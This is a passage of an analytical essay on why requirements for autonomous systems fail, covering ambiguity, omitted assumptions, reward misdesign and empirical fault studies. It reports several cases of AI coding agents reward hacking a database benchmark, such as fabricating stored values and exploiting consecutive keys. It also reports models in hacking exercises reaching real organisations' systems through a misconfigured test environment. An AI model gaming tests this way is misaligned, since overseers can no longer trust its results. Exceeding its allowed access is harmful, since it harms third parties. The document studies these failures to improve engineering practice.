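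Some vagueness may be deliberate. Governments that disagree about how much control people should keep over weapons can all endorse "appropriate" human judgment, but some might not sign a more precise definition. By the end of its dispute with the Austin school district, Waymo understood what the district was asking for and refused, so the disagreement at that point had little to do with vocabulary.

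One way to tell a misunderstanding over words from a real disagreement is to have each side state the other's position until the other side accepts the statement as accurate. If they still disagree after that, they disagree about substance rather than wording.

Supporters of the third view can reply that misunderstandings arise even when nobody gains from them. Ferrari's customers had good reason to want him to understand them, and he still recorded 232 problem remarks. The Virginia researchers had nothing to gain from getting "bearing" wrong. In commercial projects both causes are usually present, and they are hard to separate in accounts like those RAND collected. For example, when an engineer recalls that managers never explained a project's purpose, the managers may not have agreed on one.

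Defining a disputed word early is worthwhile because it can clear up a misunderstanding or bring a conflict into the open while the pickers, or whoever else stands to lose, can still bargain. But anyone who benefits from the vagueness has a reason to resist.

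## The view that no statement made in advance is complete

Clear definitions and frank conversation help a developer only if somebody already knows what is wanted. The physician who wanted software for skin diseases did not know his own main aim until Ferrari pointed out a contradiction in his example. On the fourth view, everyone who commissions an autonomous system is likewise unaware of some part of what they want, and many don't discover it until they have watched the system work.

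### Judging is easier than stating

People can often judge behaviour without being able to state the rule they are applying. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe an example in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, where they tried to write a formula for a driverless taxi's progress. The natural choice, the share of the route completed, gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops exactly halfway and to one that finishes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Knox and his colleagues would certainly prefer the second taxi, but the formula had looked reasonable until they compared the two.

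Other wishes don't exist until an event prompts them. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that has processed thousands of refunds under one hundred dollars and then pays out its first four-figure one. Somebody realises only then that a person should approve large refunds. Interviewing the manager beforehand might not have revealed this, because the manager had no view on it yet.

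This is a problem for all three of the other views. People can record a wish exactly in a formal language or pass it on intact in conversation, but only if they already have the wish. A complete list of requirements would have to include people's reactions to experiences they have not yet had.

### Why nobody can certify that the gaps are closed

Krentsel and colleagues turn this into a general argument about the requirement gap and the model gap. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the written requirements allow exactly the behaviour stakeholders would accept in every situation that could matter.

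Collecting the stakeholders' verdict on every possible run of the system would not produce a complete statement in advance, because people refine their wishes as they watch the system run, and some of what they know is tacit. Listing every run would also require describing every condition in the world that could affect the result, so the model gap would have to be closed first.

The other way would be to build a predictor of the verdicts. One trained on past verdicts can match all of them and still get the next case wrong, because many rules fit the same examples. Writing the predictor as explicit rules would require accounting for a person's tacit knowledge and changes of mind, and nobody knows how to do that.

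The argument about the model gap is that developers cannot discover what their assumptions leave out by reasoning from those assumptions. Adding detail makes the list of assumptions longer, but developers still cannot tell from the list what is missing. Real-world tests avoid this problem but cover only the conditions that arise during the test, and some conditions, such as large outages, are too dangerous or expensive to arrange. The world also changes, partly in response to the system. For example, pickers who learn that a robot always stops may start stepping in front of it.

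Krentsel and colleagues describe one exception, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, x and y, and must output (x + y) mod 256. The circuit has only 65,536 possible input pairs, and the rules of Boolean logic are fixed, so an engineer can certify that both gaps are closed for this one property. The certificate would not cover the circuit's timing, power consumption or heat tolerance.

They also distinguish an "evaluation gap", which exists when a program breaks a written requirement under conditions the developers wrote down, and the tests miss the failure. A sound proof can close this gap.

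The idea is much older than AI agents. Krentsel and colleagues connect it to the "qualification problem" that the AI researcher John McCarthy discussed in 1977, the difficulty of stating every condition under which an intended outcome should hold. Incomplete-contract theory in economics similarly starts from the fact that no contract can specify every contingency, so much of it is about who may decide when something happens that the contract does not cover. Krentsel and colleagues answer the same question for software by leaving consequential decisions with accountable people.

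### Nine shortcuts in a database

The argument shows that a team cannot be certain its statement is complete, but not how much such statements usually leave out. A team cannot certify its work whether it has overlooked one trivial wish or a thousand. Judging the size of the problem requires looking at actual cases, and the key-value store is the best documented.

The details are in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote databases to fit a specification that described the hardware, the expected workload and the properties the database must have. The researchers list nine cases of reward hacking, in which a program or a test run scored well in a way that defeated the purpose of the score. Four of them show the pattern:

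| What the program did | Result | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept one bit per key and made up the value on request | 37 times the throughput | Tests check every value in full |
| Kept 16 bytes per key and recomputed the value with the benchmark's own formula | Much less writing to disk | Each run puts a random tag in the values |
| Used each key as a position in a list, because the benchmark's keys were consecutive numbers | 17% more throughput | Each run scrambles the keys |
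| Recognised keys by a shortened code | 0.06% of answers wrong | Tests check full values over about a billion operations |

Each change in the last column amounts to a requirement or test condition that the team wrote down after seeing how a program behaved without it. Reading the code was not always enough to find a fault. One program returned a garbled value in 3 of 675 million reads, and ten audits of its code missed the fault before a test of the whole system revealed it.

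These cases fit the fourth view less well than the refund does. Krentsel and colleagues concede that preserving users' stored data is basic common sense in their field, and that a human expert would probably have rejected the program. This is a case of tacit knowledge, because the researchers did not discover a new wish.

### An inner loop and an outer loop

Krentsel and colleagues conclude that developers should keep narrowing the gaps, and they describe the work as two loops. In the inner loop, a developer or AI agent revises a program P until an evaluator E, such as a set of tests, accepts it:

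E(P, R, M) = pass

R is the written requirements and M is the conditions the developers assume. R, M and E stay fixed while the loop runs, so the loop cannot narrow either gap. It can even make matters worse, because an agent that tries thousands of versions against the same tests will tend to end up with one whose faults the tests miss. Extra reviewers help little if they work from the same documents.

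The outer loop begins when evidence from testing or use casts doubt on the program. It has five steps:

1. Preserve what is needed to reproduce the behaviour.
2. Work out whether the program, the requirements, the assumed conditions, the evaluator or a safeguard has to change.
3. Revise whichever was at fault.
4. Run the inner loop again.
5. Release the result gradually, with limits on who is exposed, conditions for stopping and a tested way back.

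In the warehouse, the outer loop would start with the picker who had to back her cart out of the aisle. The team would keep the robot's recording, trace the fault to the word "stop" in the requirements, change it to "clear the aisle", and add a test with a full cart. If the programmers only patched the robot's code, the next version built from the same requirements could block the aisle again.

### When examples stand in for a requirement

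The outer loop requires a written requirement to revise, and behaviour that software learns may not have one. To teach a car's software to recognise pedestrians, people label thousands of images, and training adjusts a neural network until its answers match the labels. Nobody at the car company writes a definition of "pedestrian" that a computer could apply to a camera image. The labelled images are the nearest thing to a definition, but no one can find what is missing by reading through them, as they might with a written definition.

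*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the "semantic gap" as the difference between what people intend a system to do and what is written in its specification. This is close to the requirement gap, but the paper focuses particularly on learning systems. It attributes the gap to surroundings too complex and changeable to describe, the complexity of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to software.

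Machine learning can produce behaviour that nobody knows how to specify, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty from writing the specification to showing that the learned behaviour matches what people intended. In their example, a network gives an 83 per cent probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26 per cent for a person and 67 per cent for a road sign. Engineers cannot fix this error by correcting a sentence in a specification.

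Developers can still set a required accuracy, but Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* that a detector can reach that accuracy and still miss objects. If the warehouse robot must detect 99 per cent of people, it would pass even when the 1 per cent it misses are all crouching at the bottom shelves.

The choice of data also determines where the system will work. Heyn and colleagues give the example of a sensor that learns to recognise electric arcs in a switchboard so that a breaker can cut the power. If engineers install the same sensor in a switchboard with different loads, or the components age, nobody can guarantee that it will still recognise an arc. Whoever picks the training recordings is therefore making a decision about requirements, perhaps without knowing it. Heyn and colleagues want developers to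 write requirements for the data as well, and to monitor the system's performance in use.

Burton and colleagues also examined AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Doctors want the patient to recover. The software uses 48 variables to place the patient in one of 750 states, and recommends treatment likely to lead to a higher-scoring state. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the software might recommend more fluid even when a doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already has too much.

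When that work appeared, standard-setters were still focusing on driver assistance in their approach to hazards that arise when a system works as designed. By 2023, Burton and McDermid were applying the resulting standard, ISO 21448, to automated driving in *Closing the gaps*, and they still found that open environments and AI made safety hard to assure.

### How rare must a crash be?

Some driving software learns from a reward, a formula that scores each moment of driving. The software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to raise its total score. The reward serves as a requirement, so an error in the formula misstates what the car is meant to do.

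Knox and colleagues checked rewards from research published between 2017 and 2020. They asked how rare crashes must be before driving earns a higher average total than staying put. One of the rewards was for crossing an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and his colleagues assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that an attempt ends after 20. The totals are then:

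- **Successful crossing:** 20 steps cost 0.2 points and arrival earns 1, which makes 0.8.
- **Crash halfway:** 10 steps cost 0.1 and the collision costs 10, which makes −10.1.
- **Staying put:** 100 steps cost 1, which makes −1.

If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and staying put earn the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. The car earns more reward by driving as long as it completes slightly more than five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving earns more reward even if the car crashes every 110 metres or so.

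The study's figures imply that a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has roughly one police-reported crash every 2,000 kilometres. The penalty for a collision would have to rise from 10 points to about 180,000 to demand even that standard. The comparison is harsh because intersections are more dangerous than open road and many small collisions are never reported to the police, but these differences hardly explain a factor of 18,000.

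Of the nine driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues could analyse, seven gave a higher total to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that stayed parked, although one of the seven came from a racing game. None of the nine required safer driving than a drunk teenager's.

Researchers have a reason to keep the penalty low. If it is heavy, a beginner that crashes constantly would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting low and raising the penalty to its true value as the driving improves. They also found that all eight teams that described their method had tuned the reward by trial and error. They warn that such a reward may suit only the software and simulator used for the tuning. But they accept changes to a reward when the designers have learned something about what they want by watching the car, as the fourth view describes.

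Later work has fixed some of this. In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) ranked the aims of driving, stopped penalising cars that ran out of time, and added a penalty for getting dangerously close to other vehicles. In simulated intersections, this penalty cut collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 per cent of runs in lighter traffic and from 62.7 to 38.8 per cent in the heaviest. But the cars left the road more often, and the reward still did not cover yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks. The remaining crashes may be due as much to imperfect learning as to the reward.

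Hand-picked numbers are still common. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated drivers 1 point for reaching their goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, which does not end the run. A driver that incurs one collision penalty and then reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25, more than the 0 it would score by never moving. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) assigns a flat −5 to any 3.2-second stretch that includes a collision.

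Another approach relies on people's ability to judge results. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a description of the task and narrows down the reward function's weights by asking people which results they prefer. This still depends on people knowing what they prefer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which measures how well a reward matches a person's preferences, warns that the measure may be misleading if the person's stated preferences differ from their true ones.

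### Who bears the cost of learning

If people learn what they want by watching a system in use, anyone near it can be harmed by its mistakes. Waymo learned this way when more incidents followed its school bus fix, and the children had not agreed to take part. In medicine, the ideal test of AI Clinician would be to follow its advice on patients who already have about a one-in-five chance of dying within 90 days. Its developers instead compared its advice with doctors' past decisions. Burton and colleagues note that this comparison required the developers to assume that doctors ignored a patient's history.

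The view that no statement is complete can also become an excuse. Anyone can do the intersection calculation by hand before any car is driven, so a team that learns only from a crash that its reward favoured crashing over parking cannot say that nobody could have known. Discussing moral responsibility, Burton and colleagues say that not knowing the consequences can excuse a manufacturer, but not if the ignorance was negligent.

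The two-gap scheme does not make this distinction. Krentsel and colleagues classify a 2026 case in which Anthropic's Claude models were doing hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a partner had misconfigured the test environment, and in three of 141,006 runs the models reached real organisations' systems. Krentsel and colleagues count this as both a requirement gap and a model gap, and say that blocking outgoing connections, a standard precaution, would have contained it. This failure is very different from not foreseeing one's own reaction to a large refund. It is worth asking of each omission whether the team could have found it beforehand with methods it already had.

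Supporters of the fourth view have good answers to the concern about danger to the public. The first is that people can watch a system before its release. The developers of Woven by Toyota's delivery robot learned from volunteers who met it in a hallway that stopping seemed worse than moving aside. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris whose requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on physical hardware revealed gaps.

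Developers can also limit where and how the system operates. Burton and colleagues mention automated driving restricted to certain stretches of motorway, in certain weather conditions and without overtaking, and city services confined to areas with detailed maps. Developers can relax these limits as evidence accumulates, but until then the system does less than its buyers wanted.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing the software in stages. It first runs on recorded or simulated data, then on live data without affecting anyone, then for a small group, and then for more and more users. The second stage suits databases better than robots, because when a robot only records what it would have done, nobody can learn how a picker would have reacted.

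Like defenders of the second view, they want monitors for the important assumptions. Here, the monitors could halt the release or restore the old version. A monitor based on the same documents as the program can have the same omissions, so they advise operators to add independent measurements.

The early stages of a staged release are unlikely to reveal rare faults, however good the monitoring. If a fault causes one crash in every 100,000 crossings, a trial of 1,000 crossings has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. A smaller trial puts fewer people at risk but is even less likely to reveal the fault. Developers can learn whether people find a robot polite by watching it in use for a few days, but for rare and deadly failures they still depend mainly on what they can work out beforehand.

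## Which causes account for most failures?

A development team has limited time before a release, and the four views imply different ways to spend it: rewriting sentences, listing domain assumptions, talking to other groups, or watching people use early versions. The right division depends on how much harm each cause does. The accidents at Warsaw, on Mars and in Tempe show how much damage one unstated fact can do, but three cases are too few to establish how often unstated facts cause failures. That requires collecting a large number of failures and tracing each one to its cause. Researchers have rarely done this, and mostly for systems that were not autonomous.

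### A failed project with an ambiguous document

If ambiguity causes most failures, it should be easy to find in a failed project with badly written requirements. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (De Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) examines such a project, called Project X, a data-processing system with a mapping component and a rule engine. Eighty people spent over 40,000 hours on it, against an original estimate of 10,000. An independent test team reported more than 100 blocking issues, and the project was cancelled in May 2009. The contractor was convinced that ambiguous requirements had caused many of the issues.

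To check how ambiguous the document was, the researchers first gave 102 of its 279 requirements to three professionals who had not worked on the project. Each wrote down the interpretation that seemed most fitting, and the three then compared their answers. They counted a difference only if they could support it with an argument or an example. They agreed on 36 requirements, had two readings of 41 and three readings of 25, so 66 were ambiguous. Two reviewers using a checklist of ambiguity types found more, judging about four in five requirements ambiguous.

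De Bruijn and Dekkers then examined 40 of the 109 blocking or urgent issues that concerned the requirements. They picked five because these looked like cases of ambiguity, and drew the other 35 at random. They blamed ambiguity only if four conditions all held:

1. The software satisfied the requirement.
2. The test team rejected it because of a different reading that was also valid.
3. The test team was not simply objecting to a design choice that the requirement left to the contractor.
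4. Clearer wording would have prevented the disagreement.

One reported issue was that users could not control the application from the keyboard, which was a requirement. The contractor had built keyboard controls, but the testers did not know about them. Both sides understood the requirement the same way, so better wording would not have helped. The researchers recorded the cause as "feature not found".

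| Cause | Issues |
|---|---|
| Incorrect implementation | 27 |
| No matching requirement | 5 |
| Feature not found by the testers | 3 |
| Nobody could reproduce the issue | 3 |
| Request for a new feature | 1 |
| Ambiguity | 1 |

The only case of ambiguity was a requirement that batch jobs finish within "a reasonable time frame", which nobody had defined. Speeding up the jobs took about 550 hours, or 2 per cent of the budget overrun.

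### How far to trust that result

Project X's contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear. Its workshops with the customer took 180 hours, and it wrote an elaborate design to pin down the meaning. Readers who expect a text to be ambiguous are much less likely to settle on one meaning without noticing the others. Project X therefore shows that a team can cope with ambiguity if it notices the problem and can ask the customer. De Bruijn and Dekkers suspect that ambiguity does more harm in a document people trust, because nobody thinks to question it. They could not determine how much of the overrun was spent working out what the requirements meant.

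Project X was not an autonomous system either, so people could spot an odd result before acting on it. It also involved few of the physical conditions that caused the trouble at Warsaw, so it is a poor test of the second view.

The 27 incorrect implementations are open to more serious doubt. The researchers used this label when the contractor admitted that the software was wrong, but a programmer can also admit to a bug that began as a misreading. One of the sampled requirements asked for an overview of old and new values "with difference percentages". All three professionals read it the same way, but it does not specify whether to divide by the old value or the new one. If a programmer had picked the wrong one and admitted the mistake when a tester complained, the researchers would probably have labelled the issue an incorrect implementation.

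De Bruijn and Dekkers rechecked 13 of the 27 issues and found no hidden ambiguity. To their surprise, nine of the 13 had no requirement behind them. The contractor had accepted the testers' comments as bugs because they seemed reasonable. Together with the five issues that had no matching requirement and the one new request, this means at least 15 of the 40 issues were about behaviour that no requirement covered. If the 14 that nobody rechecked are similar, the total is about 25. Missing requirements may therefore have been a larger problem than careless programming, the cause suggested by the headline result.

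The test team worked from the same document as the developers, so a misreading that both groups shared would never have become an issue. The sample is also so small that, even if the one ambiguous case was among the 35 random ones, the true share of such cases could be up to about one in eight.

### Ambiguity that nobody notices

Other researchers compared 40 industrial projects and found no correlation between the ambiguity of requirements and project success. They also traced defects from the test phase and found that ambiguity had not caused more of them. These results make it less likely that Project X was a fluke, but with 40 projects, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 can't be distinguished from chance. Teams with unclear documents may also have worked harder to clarify them, which would hide the harm.

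Neither result rules out damage from ambiguities that every reader misses. In *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, Ribeiro (2016) worked out which kinds of ambiguity people tend to resolve without noticing and searched three requirements documents for them. She found an average of one every 15 pages, though the rate ranged from one every 3 pages to one every 56. The teams had not detected them. She then asked each project's chief requirements engineer about the ones likely to matter most. None had caused expensive damage, and the engineers all seemed to have chosen the same reading without thinking about it. Ribeiro concluded that, for these three projects, it would have cost less not to look for these ambiguities.

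This is the best evidence against the formalisers' main argument, but agreement among engineers does not make a reading right. The software engineers in the water-pump example agreed on the dangerous reading. Ribeiro's chief engineers were also judging their own projects.

### Faults in spacecraft and other critical systems

The main causes look different when researchers keep asking why a fault occurred. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, studied safety-related errors that testers found in the software of two NASA space probes, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. These were errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. For each, she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake had led to it, and what weakness in the development process had made that mistake likely.

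In 52 per cent of the Voyager errors and 47 per cent of the Galileo errors, the software performed a function but did not follow the requirements. On Project X, these would probably have counted as incorrect implementations. Lutz found that the main human mistake behind them was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors involving this mistake also involved a missing requirement.

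Other errors lay in the interfaces between the software and the rest of the spacecraft. These came overwhelmingly from miscommunication between the developers and another group, often the systems engineers, rather than within a team, which supports the third view. But the underlying weaknesses included undocumented hardware behaviour, which fits the second view. Imprecise specifications were more strongly linked to safety-related faults than to others, while errors that did not affect safety were more likely to arise during design. Counting every bug equally therefore understates the danger from bad requirements.

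Ten years later, Lutz and Mikulski, in *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, separated missing requirements from misunderstood ones. They read 326 reports from tests of the two Mars rovers due for launch in 2003, and the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight.

| | Rover tests | Spacecraft in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Reports examined | 326 | 189 |
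| Somebody discovered a new requirement | 38 | 18 |
| Somebody misunderstood an existing requirement | 27 | 7 |

The misunderstandings arose when software that worked correctly surprised testers and operators. On one spacecraft, for example, "deploy" meant closing an instrument cover and "stow" meant opening it. Of the 18 requirements that emerged in flight, 11 led to new software. Of those 11, four made up for failing hardware and seven dealt with unusual events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft. At least some of these fit the fourth view, since nobody could have planned for every way old hardware might fail. But requirements of either kind were involved in only 13 per cent of the critical reports from flight.

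Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, asked developers at AT&T about faults in a system with over a million lines of code. The developers attributed 25.2 per cent of design and coding faults to an incomplete or missing design, 9.8 per cent to an ambiguous design, 5.4 per cent to incomplete or missing requirements, and 2.0 per cent to ambiguous requirements. They attributed a further 17.8 per cent to lack of knowledge, which the questionnaire defined as not realising there was something one needed to know.

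Faults caused by ambiguous requirements were rare but took the longest to fix, at over nine days each by the researchers' weighting. They accounted for only about 3.5 per cent of the total effort, calculated as frequency multiplied by repair time. The true share may be higher, because the detailed survey left out faults that developers had already classified as requirements problems. Perry and Stieg also could not check the answers, which were anonymous recollections up to nine months old.

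Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* contains the count most relevant to autonomous systems. It covers 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which automation behaved unexpectedly, mostly in spacecraft, rockets and aircraft. Prokop judged that extra code could have prevented 40 per cent of them. The code was missing because some situations had not been anticipated and some requirements had been left out. Ordinary programming errors accounted for 16 per cent.

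Prokop's team also judged that nobody could reasonably have known about the problem beforehand in 16 per cent of the incidents. This is some of the only numerical evidence on the fourth view, and it suggests that most omissions were avoidable. But the judgement was subjective, and the unknowns were mainly about physics and unusual situations, so we can learn little from it about wishes that people discover only by watching a system work. Prokop also did not try to determine why the programmers wrote the software as they did.

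### What practitioners blame

The Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE) surveys rely on the opinions of people in the industry. Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed answers from 228 companies in ten countries. One person from each company chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and marked any that had been a major cause of project failure.

| Problem | Companies that chose it | Companies that blamed it for failure |
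|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 | 43 |
| Communication flaws between team and customer | 93 | 45 |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract, with several possible readings | 76 | 28 |
| Not enough time | 72 | 24 |

These findings can support all four views. Hidden requirements could be unstated facts or undiscovered wishes, and 20 companies said that one cause of their problems was a customer who does not know what he wants. Companies most often blamed failure on communication with the customer, much as RAND's interviewees blamed misunderstandings about a project's purpose. But "terminological problems" was also on the list and did not reach the top ten. Most companies do not attribute any misunderstandings between groups to vocabulary, though they might not notice if that were the cause.

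Ambiguity ranks much higher when researchers ask only about flaws in the requirements text. Gentili and Falessi (2024), in *Characterizing Requirements Smells*, interviewed ten practitioners at the Italian branch of the missile maker MBDA, who chose from 12 kinds of flaw. Eight put ambiguity among the three most severe, and seven put it among the three most frequent. One explained that obvious ambiguities are easy to resolve before coding, but some go undetected until integration testing or even maintenance. A later survey of 58 people at the company also ranked ambiguity among the most severe and most frequent flaws.

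These practitioners may be right about their own systems, which are safety-critical and have little in common with Project X. But the contractor on Project X was just as sure, and could blame the customer's document instead of its own work. Ambiguity is also easier to see than an omission, which goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. I therefore expect opinions to overstate the share of failures caused by ambiguity.

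### Counts from autonomous systems

Recent studies that count the causes of failures in autonomous systems mostly don't trace them further back than the code. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) identifies 1,331 root causes behind the bug fixes in two driving systems and labels 887 of them "algorithm". The most frequently corrected algorithms handled evasive actions, particularly around obstacles. Some of these bugs were probably coding errors, and others may have begun with a requirement that misdescribed how a car should avoid an obstacle, but the label doesn't distinguish between them.

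Older bug counts have the same limit. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on fault diagnosis in autonomous heavy vehicles, draws on one set of 499 bugs in the driving programs Apollo and Autoware and another of 221 bugs in robot software. The robot failures often involved several communicating components, even when the repair changed only one file. Earlier work cited by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues found that autonomous components needed more bug fixes per thousand lines of code than other components, but the difference does not explain what caused the bugs.

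*ReqEvolve* (2026) classifies just 31 failures in software that an AI model wrote in response to users' requests. Fourteen arose because the new code did not use existing classes or call functions written earlier, while in only two the code computed the wrong metric. The model had less trouble understanding what to build than fitting it into the existing program. However, the researchers judged the results against set criteria, so they could not have detected unmet wishes that those criteria omitted.

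### Why the figures cannot be pooled

| Study and system | Method | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Bruijn and Dekkers: data processing | Tracing causes | 40 serious test issues | 1 from ambiguity, at least 15 with no requirement |
| Comparison of 40 industrial projects | Correlation and tracing causes | Ambiguity, project success and test defects | No link between ambiguity and success |
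| Ribeiro: three projects | Inspection, then engineers' verdicts | Unnoticed ambiguities | No expensive damage among those reviewed |
| Lutz: Voyager and Galileo | Asking why three times | 209 safety-related errors | Mainly misunderstood or missing requirements and interfaces |
| Lutz and Mikulski: rovers and seven spacecraft | Classifying reports | 515 anomalies | 56 new requirements, 34 misunderstandings |
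| Perry and Stieg: AT&T real-time system | Developer survey | Design and coding faults | 2.0% ambiguous requirements, 5.4% incomplete ones |
| Prokop: mostly aerospace | Expert judgement | 55 incidents | 40% missing code |
| Méndez Fernández and colleagues: many industries | Opinion survey | Votes from 228 companies | 48% chose incomplete or hidden requirements |
| Gentili and Falessi: defence software | Interviews | Rankings by ten people | 8 put ambiguity among the most severe flaws |
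| *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*: two driving systems | Classifying repairs | 1,331 root causes in code | 887 labelled "algorithm" |

Omissions were more common than ambiguities in studies that traced faults and counted the two separately. This was true of both Project X and AT&T's system, which are very different, so the pattern is probably real. It is evidence against the strongest form of the formalisers' view, though a fixed sentence pattern or a completeness check can also expose an omission. It doesn't show which of the other three views is right. A requirement can be missing because nobody stated an obvious fact, because it got lost between two groups, or because nobody wanted it yet, and most of these studies don't distinguish between these causes.

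An average across the table would be meaningless, because the studies would classify the same failure differently. One example is the warehouse robot that stopped in the aisle and forced a picker to back her cart out. Under the conditions used on Project X, the cause would be a missing requirement, because no valid reading of "shall stop" means "clear the aisle". Lutz might have traced it to poor communication between the pickers and the manufacturer. Prokop would probably have recorded missing code, and anyone classifying repairs would have written "algorithm". In a survey, the purchasing manager might have complained about changing requirements.

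The studies also cover failures found at different stages. Testers remove many faults before release, so causes that are common in testing may be rare in accidents, or vice versa. Accident reports can miss causes that arose during development, because investigators do not always examine how the software was made. Leveson found that several reports on spacecraft accidents implicated the software, but the investigators had never examined its development.

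### A study that could settle the question

De Bruijn and Dekkers suggest repeating their work on a project whose requirements people believe to be good, and on projects where organisational or political barriers make communication difficult. Both would test whether Project X avoided harm only because its team was alert to problems.

To compare all four causes, researchers would have to follow several autonomous systems from the first request through at least a year of use. Before anything went wrong, outside readers would record how they understood each requirement, and stakeholders would describe what they wanted in a range of invented situations. Without these records, it is too easy to decide after a failure that a sentence was obviously ambiguous or that everybody had always wanted something else. For each failure, two investigators working separately would then answer four questions:

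- Did the developers follow a valid reading that the stakeholders had not intended?
- Did the software depend on a false assumption about its surroundings?
- Did somebody outside the development team already know the missing wish or fact?
- Did any stakeholder express the wish before seeing the system work?

A failure could count towards more than one cause, and the investigators would record the injuries, delay and cost as well as the number of failures.

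Having several teams build the same system from the same document would also help. If their programs behave differently in some situation, the document probably left a choice open. If the programs all behave alike and the users object, the document probably omitted something or every team misread it in the same way. Prokop cites an experiment in which programs written from one specification failed together far more often than chance would explain, so researchers should expect many shared failures.

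The main obstacle to studying which causes account for most failures is that companies hold the necessary early drafts, test results and incident records, and have little reason to publish them.

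## Can people check that a formal version says what they meant?

Ambiguity seems to cause fewer failures than missing requirements do, but formal requirements could still be worth writing if they let people catch mistakes before the software is built. This requires someone who knows the goal to read the formal version and tell whether it is right. Checking RTX's 21 requirements this way took about 30 hours, and most stakeholders have neither that much time nor the training of RTX's engineers.

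### Judging what a robot would do

Researchers who work with temporal logic often call it easy for humans to interpret. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Participants saw maps of a simple capture-the-flag game in which a blue robot has to fetch a flag and carry it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Each map came with a specification that limited the blue robot's movements. The specifications were based on signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities and time limits. Participants had to decide whether the blue robot would win no matter what it did within those limits. If a specification made the blue robot fetch the flag in time but let it run into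 a red robot on the way, the correct answer was that the blue robot could lose.

On average, participants judged 45 per cent of the cases correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to answer "valid", and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let the robot lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning route and stopped once they found it. Approving an invalid specification is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the approved specification permits an accident.

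Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main trouble. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A picker checking rules for her own warehouse might do better, since everyone in the experiment was new to the game. But her rules may also be harder to check, because winning the game is a far simpler goal than "give way to people".

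### A light that comes on once

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people misread single formulas. One of their questions concerns a panel with a red light. The task is to write in temporal logic that the light is on at exactly one moment, which need not be the first. Here is one answer:

F (red ∧ X G ¬red)

In words, the light is on at some moment and off at every moment after that. Most readers will find that this matches the sentence. The table compares the two on four runs.

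| Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 onwards | Allowed by the sentence | Allowed by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | off | off | yes | yes |
| off | off | off | off | no | no |
| on | off | on | off | no | yes |
| on | on | on | off | no | yes |

The formula is wrong about the last two runs. F only requires that some suitable moment exists, and the last moment when the light is on always qualifies. A reader who takes F to mean the first moment when the light is on can easily miss this. If "red" stood for a drone releasing a parcel, the drone could drop three parcels at three different houses and still satisfy the formula.

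A correct version needs one more operator. The formula p U q, read "p until q", means that q is true now or later and that p is true at every moment before then. The answer is:

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

The light is off until a moment when it is on, and after that moment it stays off.

Fifteen students misread F in this way, and so did the writers of four answers from researchers who had used the logic before. Greenman and colleagues also found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. Their error rates were higher for writing formulas than for explaining them:

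| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning English into a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out G. For the school bus rule, this gives bus_signals → stopped, which applies only at the first moment of the run. Half of the 57 students and nine of the later 11 also missed that U ("until") requires its second condition to become true eventually. "The robot shall wait until the picker leaves" seems to allow the robot to keep waiting if the picker never leaves. The formula waiting U picker_gone is false in that case.

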